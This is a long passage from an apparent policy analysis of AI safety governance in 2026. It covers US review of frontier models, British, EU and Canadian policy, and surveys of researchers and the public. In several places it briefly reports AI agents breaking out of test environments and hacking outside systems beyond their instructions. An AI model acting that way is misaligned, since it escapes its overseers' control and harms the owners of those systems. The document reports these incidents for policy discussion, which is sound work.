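By late June some analysts had concluded that the administration was licensing models despite its promise not to. A LessWrong forum post, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, had already predicted that frontier labs would in effect have to take part. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that events had proved this view correct. It complained that nobody, apparently including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. The liberal Center for American Progress also concluded that the administration was licensing models. Adam Conner wrote both its article and the October one in Lawfare, so they count as one opinion.

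The argument is based mainly on the order of events. Commerce blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, OpenAI accepted a request two weeks later, and officials then gave OpenAI a "green light". By October Commerce had also reviewed a top model from Google, according to Curi. A company that has seen all this will probably not risk refusing a request.

Tillipman describes a less visible kind of pressure. Federal agencies buy a lot of AI, and they can favour suppliers whose models have been through the government's review. That preference can become a condition of sale without a new law. A cloud security programme called FedRAMP followed a similar path. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and later became law. Contractors can also pass the requirement on to their own suppliers, so it may reach a developer that has never dealt with the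 government.

Others think the main problem is that the system is still voluntary. An article in Just Security argued that the purpose of a safety regime is to "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", which a voluntary regime can't do. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a market-minded research centre, liked the order's voluntary approach because it did not make every model wait for federal permission. But in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Stout also warned that the review could become a gatekeeper that favours established companies.

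Both camps could be right about different companies. A large lab that sells to the government and has foreign customers has little choice but to cooperate. A small developer with no government or foreign customers could probably decline, at least until officials took an interest in it. That makes the system a poor substitute for what the scientists wanted, since they should worry most about developers that won't cooperate.

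The secrecy bothers people on both sides. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order depends on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. An ordinary licence comes with published conditions and usually a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could use secret rules to let one political party see a new model before an election and keep it from the other. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with disclosure and court review.

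The scientists' "legal compact" would presumably have bound the government as well as developers. In June, the administration went further towards compulsion than its own order had suggested, but it relied on discretion rather than a law that companies or other countries could read.

### Why Washington moved

Mythos is a much better explanation for the testing agreements, the executive order and the export controls than AI agents' hacking of outside systems, which became news in July, too late to have caused them. Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, and the White House was considering an order by early May. The Center for American Progress and the Future of Life Institute both connect the order to Mythos.

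The hacking incidents help to explain the Accord, whose promise about unintended access describes almost exactly what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done. The administration was also under pressure before the midterm elections of 3 November, and on the day of the signing The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. The elections were probably not the only motive, because officials set deadlines for a month after them.

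The security agencies' influence is clearer in who gained power than in why the policy changed. The NSA's director, not CAISI, decides which models count as covered, and the director of national intelligence leads the task force. But Emil Michael of the Pentagon was among the officials wary of new rules, while Curi names Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, as having encouraged some oversight behind the scenes. Neither Bessent nor Wiles runs a security agency, and the Commerce Department issued the export controls.

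Some company leaders helped to stop the May signing, after which the government's access period shrank, while others asked for a slowdown in September. Company leaders certainly had access to the president, and some had given large sums to his supporters. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, for example, gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. The administration has so far accepted the companies' offers to police themselves and has not taken up Amodei's request for a law. Industry influence therefore seems to explain why the measures are voluntary better than it explains why they exist.

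The talks with China also had mixed effects. Bessent supported both the talks and some oversight at home, and the stated aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors fits the measures of May and June. But Fortune (2026) reported that Trump also cited the American lead over China when he cancelled the signing, and the export controls shut out allies as well as rivals. If the government had been designing its domestic rules to win Chinese cooperation, it would probably have wanted Beijing to be able to see them, but the framework was secret.

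Another possible explanation is that the administration disliked Anthropic. The two had been in a dispute over a defence contract since February, and a court had temporarily blocked the government's attempts to label the company a supply chain risk and ban its technology from federal agencies. The dispute could have made officials quicker to act in June, but it does not explain why they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

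There is the least evidence that the scientists' own warnings influenced policy. The scientists met in London in April, but Tsinghua AIR published their full statement on 27 May, more than three weeks after the White House's plans had become news. Trump then signed a weaker order than the one he had cancelled. The scientists may have spoken to officials privately, which news reports often miss. They may also have affected policy indirectly, through the AI company staff and leaders who began asking for similar things in July and September, but neither route can be traced.

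A few documents would help to separate these explanations. The drafts of the May order, and a record of who changed them, would show how the phone calls affected the order and whether anyone had borrowed from the scientists. The file behind the export controls would show whether officials had test results or were acting mainly on a grievance. The unpublished framework may be the most useful. If its threshold covers only hacking, that would point to Mythos and the security agencies. If it also covers biological risks or models that evade human control, incidents or scientists' warnings become more likely causes.

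Officials' next decisions will also be informative. The task force has 120 days, so it should finish early in 2027, about when the companies' standards are due. If it recommends compulsory audits after several quiet months, fear of the next headline would not explain that recommendation well. If an auditor finds a serious problem and the company releases the model anyway, officials will have to decide whether to use export controls again or allow the release.

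## Britain, the European Union and Canada compared

Some of the scientists who signed the Shanghai and London statements live outside the United States. Bengio and Hinton are based in Canada, and other signatories of the same or similar texts work in Britain and continental Europe, so their views might be closer to their own governments' policies than Russell's are to US policy. The EU comes closest to what they signed, because it puts legal duties on the developers of the most capable models. Britain tests such models, but no law requires the testing. At the end of 2025, Canada had a small AI safety institute and no AI law.

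### What changed at the British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that the government set up in 2023, according to Kraus (2025) in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. Kyle called the change a way of "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. People understandably took the new name as a signal to Washington.

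The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the name reflected "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle argued that the government could not achieve its plans for AI-led growth unless the risks were reduced.

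The institute said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kraus considers a retreat from a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation. That was a loss for researchers who work on those subjects, but the IDAIS scientists had not asked for such work. Their London statement a year later was mostly about hacking and biological misuse, both of which are on Kyle's list. Loss of control is not on the list, but it returned to British policy in October 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named it as a danger to hospitals and utilities.

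By then the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that they were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and testing the models' safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours in a recent evaluation. The institute's work is close to what the scientists asked for, which was that governments build their own capacity to evaluate AI.

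Britain gives Bengio practical help too by hosting the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, but this does not commit the government to any of the rules he wants.

The institute's weakness is that it has no right of access to companies' models or to information about them. The day after Washington lifted its block on early access, Narayan said that ministers had spent several weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to models before release, which implies that they might have lost it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that the institute "is not a regulator". Companies can decline to show it a model or to disclose an incident. If it thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the institute has no legal power to stop the release.

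### The law that Britain promised

The Labour Party came to power in July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. A strong bill would have given the scientists much of what they wanted. But in 2025 the government published a plan for AI opportunities and kept postponing the bill, as Kraus noted that August.

Ministers sounded more willing to legislate in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked outside systems. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary", and told developers not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks. The scientists held a similar view of what developers should do, but would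 have wanted a penalty for those who didn't comply.

The British government turned to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill instead of a separate AI law. The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan wanted to consider how organisations could report near misses and how others could learn from AI incidents. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under a law) would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

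People disagree about how much power this would give ministers. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) warned that they would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The scientists would probably welcome powers that broad. But the government has described the clause as a way to learn from incidents, and the extent of the powers depends largely on rules it hasn't written yet. Even on Smith's reading, inspecting a developer is different from making it prove that a model is safe before release. The bill was nearly through Parliament in late November, when the Commons considered the Lords' changes, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

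The Commons committee wanted far more. It found that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance" and listed ten gaps. Several match the scientists' demands closely:

- no defined thresholds for unacceptable risk
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
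- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models

The committee of MPs also recommended an international convention on AI safety and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing party, so the recommendations did not come only from the opposition, but the government is free to reject them.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the main idea. He told the BBC that a law on frontier AI might mean that Britain "lost access to the frontier models". He thought that a legal duty to carry out independent tests before release would be counter-productive, and that no country could pass such a law alone. Corbett (2026) reported him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

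The fear of losing access is realistic, since American companies build most of the best models and the US government has shown that it can cut foreigners off. According to Constantin, officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. Companies could withhold their models from a country even if it had a legal right to test them.

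But Washington blocked the institute's access in 2026, when Britain had no such law, so avoiding regulation had not protected that access. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A developer that refused those terms would lose British customers, and whether it would accept that loss depends on how strict the terms were. The EU is a useful test case, though developers would lose a much bigger market by leaving it.

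Reynolds objected to Britain acting alone, which is still quite different from the Trump administration's position. Kratsios objected to international control of AI in principle. The scientists also want countries to act together, and Britain could propose this when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. But each government may use the others' inaction as a reason to wait.

Reynolds, the business secretary, also doesn't seem to speak for everyone in the British state. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had just called for testing before release to become the norm. Their positions could be compatible, since a norm need not be a law, but a scientist who signed the London statement would sound more like Metreweli than Reynolds.

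### The EU's binding rules

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties mostly concern transparency, and the IDAIS scientists would probably consider them useful but insufficient.

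Article 55 is much closer to what they signed. It applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations of computing. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack

The EU therefore requires much of the safety assurance that the scientists called for in Shanghai, at least from companies that offer their models in Europe, wherever those companies are based.

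On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. The Act lets it demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* suggests the office as one venue for European and American officials to exchange ideas.

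The Act is vague about what a good evaluation looks like, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Bengio was one of the chairs who drafted the chapter on safety and security. The chapter lists four risks for developers to examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta. Bengio didn't speak for the EU in this role, but he did influence it, whereas there is no comparable evidence that the IDAIS scientists influenced the White House.

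The Act still falls short of the statements. Developers do most of the testing themselves and don't need permission to release a model. The Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but not building systems that copy themselves or seek power. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable how far the Act covers a model that a lab uses only internally. Such a model could cause harm if it escaped. Virkkunen's claim that the Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems therefore seems too confident.

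The EU has also deferred the Act's "high-risk" rules by 16 months in a package called the Digital Omnibus, Brookings reports, although the transparency rules took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. Despite their name, the high-risk rules mainly cover uses such as choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness or marking exams, where a mistake can ruin someone's life but does not endanger other people. People who care about discrimination had good reason to be angry about the delay, but it took little away from what the IDAIS scientists had asked for, because the duties in Article 55 are separate from these rules.

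### Canada

Bengio and Hinton, two of the most famous people in the field, live in Canada, but their fame seems to have led to little legislation there. Justin Trudeau's government had proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. The bill died in January 2025 when Trudeau suspended Parliament, two weeks before Trump took office.

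Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon. In his first speech as minister, that June, Solomon said Canada would move away from putting too much weight on warnings and regulation, The Canadian Press reported. His priorities were to help Canadian AI companies grow, get more people to use AI, build public trust in it and keep control of the technology in Canada. Of these, only trust has much to do with safety, and a minister can pursue it through privacy rules or labels on deepfakes without testing frontier models. In September, Solomon appointed a task force to advise on a new national strategy, covering safe AI, adoption, investment and computing infrastructure, among other subjects.

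In the same month as Solomon's speech, Carney hosted a G7 summit in Alberta that issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus found that the word "safety" never appears in it. The statement expresses concern about power grids and about people missing out on the technology, and includes a plan to help small businesses adopt AI. Canada, as host, presumably had more say over the draft than most, but the United States also had to accept it, so it is imperfect evidence of what Carney's government would have written alone.

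Canada kept the word "safety" in the name of its institute, which has the same initials, CAISI, as its American counterpart. The institute launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is about C$10 million a year, enough to fund useful research but very little compared with the cost of building the models. It signed a memorandum of understanding with its British counterpart in 2025. Like the British institute, it has no power to make a company hand over a model.

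In 2025, Bengio and Hinton disagreed with their government about compulsory testing roughly as much as Russell did with his. The tone was different, since nobody in Ottawa dismissed existential risk the way Kratsios had, and Canada welcomed the UN scientific panel.

### Did everyone turn towards growth?

Kraus argued in August 2025 that liberal democracies in general were retreating from AI safety, citing many examples besides the G7 statement. The European Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability, and Sweden's prime minister wanted to pause the AI Act. NATO announced a plan to bring new technologies into use within 24 months and wrote of a need to "win the technology adoption race". Japan passed a law to promote AI.

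Trump was surely responsible for some of this, because governments negotiating with Washington over tariffs and defence had reasons not to annoy it over AI. Kraus thinks that Trump can't be the whole explanation, and the best evidence for this comes from France, which was evidently worried about competitiveness before Trump returned to office. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, although it had proposed such rules itself 18 months earlier. In those 18 months, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Mistral, a French start-up, had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former French minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral".

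Kraus's case is stronger on what governments said than on what they did, since a government can delete the word "safety" from a communiqué and keep paying people to test models for it. The international network of AI safety institutes, for example, now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but the German Marshall Fund notes that the United States stayed in it, alongside eight other countries and the EU. Kraus acknowledged exceptions at the time, including joint tests by several institutes, but saw them as increasingly rare.

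The EU's rules for frontier models are the most important exception. The EU seems to have kept them by choice, not just because its laws are slow to repeal. When it amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, it postponed the rules on hiring and credit but let the Commission's powers over the most capable models begin on time. That choice may have been easy to reconcile with its pursuit of growth, since the frontier rules fall on a few rich companies, most of them American, while the postponed rules would have fallen on thousands of European ones.

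Britain's turn towards growth also looks less complete in hindsight. By October 2026 its government was planning for incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions, and had promised to support ways to verify claims about how companies develop AI. The scientists had asked for research of this kind. Britain's position on the law was roughly the same after Reynolds's remarks in December as when Kraus wrote.

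### An American gap or a Western one

The table compares the four governments on some of the scientists' demands. The Canadian column describes the position at the end of 2025.

| Demand | US (federal) | Britain | EU | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body that can evaluate models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, small |
| Legal duty to test for severe risks | No | No | Yes | No |
| Legal duty to report serious AI incidents | No | Under consideration | Yes | No |
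| Power to restrict a dangerous model | Used export controls | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on building self-copying or power-seeking systems | No | No | No | No |

The EU has made testing compulsory, but Britain, Canada and the United States have not, so signatories from those three countries who call for it are asking for something their own governments have not enacted. No government in the table, including the EU, has adopted the scientists' red lines.

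The American federal government stands out instead for its hostility to international bodies. Britain and Canada left the scientists' demands out of their laws, but they supported the scientific reviews that Washington opposed. Reynolds's main complaint about a national law was that it would not be international.

Some US states also regulate frontier AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the German Marshall Fund. New York has a very similar law. In December 2025 Trump issued an order aimed at restricting such state laws, and lawyers expected opponents to challenge the order in court. On paper, California, where Russell lives, requires more of frontier developers than the British government does. A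 safety scientist in Berkeley is therefore arguably closer in his views to the law where he lives than a colleague in Oxford is.

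## Whether the signatories speak for their profession or the public

Many AI researchers share the signatories' worries, although few name human extinction as their biggest one. In 2023 researchers were divided over whether AI development should slow down, whereas most Americans now think it is moving too fast. Signatories who want a slowdown may therefore have more support among the American public than they had in their own field.

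### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most careful large survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, when a group in Berkeley wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 people took part, or about 15%.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. They asked a different random group how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the typical researcher doesn't seem to consider the danger negligible.

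Most participants (68%) also thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

One set of questions was about Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system might follow its instructions to the letter and still not do what people wanted. A small majority, 54%, called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Safety research in general had more support, with 70% wanting society to prioritise it more.

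Respondents disagreed most about how fast AI should progress. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 27% the current pace and 39% a faster one. They were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they couldn't object that a slowdown would help China.

The participants came from many countries, but the median risk estimate was at least 5% among those who had studied in the United States, Europe or Asia. Western researchers don't seem to differ much from the rest on this point.

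These questions covered risk, speed and research priorities, so the answers don't show how many researchers want compulsory testing or international red lines, which are the IDAIS scientists' main demands.

### Who answered, and what has happened since

A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

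AI Impacts has a fairly good reply. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced that figure by themselves. This comparison is weaker evidence against nonresponse like Dietterich's, because a researcher who has thought about extinction and finds the idea silly would not be in that group and might well ignore the next invitation.

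Still, the survey looks much better than a poll of people who have chosen to come to an event about AI risk. Before one such event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Signatories of a public statement are even more self-selected, since they signed because they agreed with it. The 1,171 signatures on the employees' letter of July 2026 likewise show that many people in the industry are worried, but not what share of the industry they make up.

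The survey's age is a bigger problem, because AI has improved greatly since 2023 and researchers may have changed their minds. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but a year later its FAQ still described the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark for expert opinion this November.

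There is some evidence that the signatories' views are closer to those of their profession than when they began. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, compared with 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023. Some of the difference may come from wording, since the 2023 question didn't offer stopping as an option, and some may come from who took part.

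### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London got very different results by asking a different question. They asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Participants wrote their own answers, and the team sorted 3,718 of them into topics. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk. Another 4% mentioned aligning or controlling AI systems. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

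Karanam takes this as a corrective to headlines about extinction, and it is one as a description of what researchers worry about most. But it doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because somebody can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about deepfakes. With several dozen topics, every percentage was bound to be small. Even malicious use was the main worry of only one researcher in nine, which doesn't mean the other eight are unconcerned about it.

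AI Impacts also criticises the UCL team's methods, though it has an obvious interest in defending its own. It reports a 4% response rate for what is apparently the same survey, and complains that the team excluded about a fifth of completed questionnaires.

Both surveys suggest that the London statement is closer to ordinary opinion in the field than the Shanghai one. The London scientists wrote mostly about criminals and terrorists using AI, which is close to the most common answer in the UCL team's survey. In 2023, 73% of researchers surveyed thought that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. When researchers could answer in their own words, they mentioned the subject of the Shanghai statement, systems that deceive their developers or escape control, much less often.

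### Researchers who reject the alarm

Some well-known computer scientists think the signatories are wrong. One is Yann LeCun, who is as distinguished as Bengio and Hinton and blames recent incidents mainly on engineering failures. He disagrees with Bengio more about whether engineers can keep powerful AI safe than about whether anyone will build it. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", in a post that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites.

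The same reference list includes *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They think people can manage AI much as they have managed earlier technologies. Karanam found a similar attitude among the UCL team's respondents, who tended to write about who uses today's systems and for what.

These critics aren't isolated either. In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A little surprisingly, the same population gave extinction a median probability of 5%. Perhaps they thought the public was worried about the wrong things, or thought 5% was low.

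A headline such as "scientists call for red lines" is misleading if readers take "scientists" to mean the profession rather than some eminent members of it. The evidence doesn't show that the profession rejects red lines either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of American and Chinese AI experts on which risks they believe in and how to address each one. It predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority", but also that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent.

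### American polls on slowing down

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, an independent research centre, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought it that important for the government to compete with China, the Trump administration's main reason for avoiding regulation. And 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

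Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for a September Politico poll. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it "almost certain". Given a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% preferred to continue. About half believed that AI company leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26% suspected the warnings were marketing.

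CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That is closer to the position of the IDAIS scientists, who mostly want tests and the power to delay a release, than to the superintelligence statement, which calls for a ban.

Campaign groups have asked more specific questions. In the best-known result, from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 US adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute was collecting signatures for the same position while it measured public support for it. Three days after publishing the survey, it released the superintelligence statement, which made "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the ban.

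The poll may still be accurate. The institute points to an independent one, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. But a campaigning sponsor chooses the questions in its own poll, and small differences in the questions can change the answers a lot.

All these polls sampled Americans. They show nothing about whether people in Britain, Canada or the EU agree with the scientists who live there.

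### How the wording changes the answers

The table compares five questions about slowing or stopping AI. The first was for researchers and the others were for the American public.

| Survey | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Which pace would make them most optimistic | 35% slower, 27% current, 39% faster |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
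| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks, or continued development for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Whether development is too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for a pause was lower in the Politico poll than in the institute's poll a year earlier, even though AI agents had hacked outside systems and several company leaders had called for a slowdown in the meantime. The most likely reason is that Politico's question mentioned what people would give up, while the institute's asked about a pause "until it is proven safe", which doesn't suggest any drawbacks.

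The Future of Life Institute also gave respondents a description of superhuman AI before asking for their views. The description, reproduced in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), mentions both benefits and risks, and adds that many AI researchers believe such systems could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks". Some explanation was probably unavoidable, since many respondents knew little about the idea, but their answers show what people think after reading a description that most voters will never read.

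Some respondents also supported conflicting proposals. Among those who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. This is a common problem when surveys ask about one proposal at a time, because it is easier to approve of a proposal than to choose between several.

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two visions of AI, and 80% chose the one with human control, protected children, strong privacy rights and companies that are accountable for harm (*New Poll*, 2026). The other offered fast progress, few heavy rules and markets that decide what works. The result is limited evidence of public opinion because only the first vision was attractive. Someone who cared only about children or privacy would have picked it, whatever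 they thought about frontier models.

On a narrower question in that poll, 76% agreed that AI systems must not be designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. These prohibitions are close to the red lines from Beijing, and the result is decent evidence that Americans approve of those red lines when they hear them. But the question included no counterargument, so support would probably fall somewhat in a real debate about a treaty.

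Other campaigners have worded their survey questions less subtly. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could soon be used dangerously, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or blackmail users. Only 63% said yes, which is perhaps more striking than the wording.

### How much people care

Answering a pollster is easy, and people may do it on subjects they rarely think about. In the institute's 2025 poll, only about half of adults had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency, and 44% had used AI tools minimally or not at all. People who rarely think about a subject, or have little experience of it, can change their minds quickly once politicians start to argue about it.

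AI mattered more to voters by autumn 2026, when data centres had become an issue in several midterm races. But voters who are angry about a data centre don't necessarily fear losing control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. Theusch could well agree with Bengio that AI is moving too fast, but the tests Bengio wants wouldn't protect Theusch's job.

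People who work on AI also tend to expect much more good from it than the public does, as the Pew Research Center found when it surveyed 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 members of the American public. The London scientists based their demands on forecasts of what AI would soon be able to do. Someone who sees little to gain from AI may want a slowdown for different reasons, and may not care much about testing.

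### Governments and everyone else at the UN

None of these surveys singles out officials or legislators, who would be the most useful people to ask. The UCL team's sample included some researchers who work in government, but Karanam gives no separate results for them. An anonymous survey of officials could show whether they agree with the scientists more than their governments' texts suggest. It still wouldn't show what their governments' policy is, since civil servants carry out many policies they dislike.

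Written submissions before the UN's July meeting in Geneva allow a rough comparison between governments and other groups. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Brookings reports that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. On this evidence, the signatories' priorities resemble those of other people outside government.

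This is probably weaker evidence about Western governments than it seems. Most of the UN's 193 members aren't Western, and many are poor countries with good reason to worry about missing out on AI. Their answers could put capacity-building first in the overall ranking even if every Western government had chosen safety. The other groups were self-selected too, since organisations that write to the UN about AI governance are more likely than most to worry about AI.

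### Public support and the right to speak for people

Americans seem willing to give scientists a say. When the Future of Life Institute asked in 2025 who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, with national regulators a close second. University researchers were among the most trusted sources of advice on AI safety, although one person in five trusted nobody. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue, but supporters of the two parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

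Trusting scientists in general doesn't settle which ones to follow, and LeCun and Bengio would give a president very different advice. The people polled also didn't choose the signatories, and can't replace them if they sign something unpopular. A majority that wants AI to slow down hasn't necessarily approved of a threshold for hacking tests, or of an inspection system that gives China access to American labs. Governments are elected on many issues at once, and can lawfully ignore the majority on any one of them. In the Politico poll, 44% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted to pause AI development, but they had helped elect a president who opposes a pause and has the power to negotiate about it.

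## What a joint Chinese and Western statement shows about agreement between states

The signatories of a joint statement may not reflect their governments' policy, and this doubt applies at least as strongly to the Western signatories as to the Chinese ones. Sceptics usually start with the Chinese signatories, and their doubt is reasonable. Even Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that takes Chinese experts' warnings seriously, cautioned that the expert views it had collected around Trump's visit in May 2026 "do not reflect official government policy".

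One view is that the Chinese signatories are a worried minority with little influence on policy. A conflicting view is that they can't speak freely, so they sign only what the Party finds convenient. If the second view is right, a Chinese signature is poor evidence of what the scientist believes but fairly good evidence of what the government will tolerate.

### When a signature is evidence

A signature is evidence of a government's position only if the signatory would be less likely to sign when the government disagrees. How eminent the signatories are and how firmly they believe the text don't matter for this purpose.

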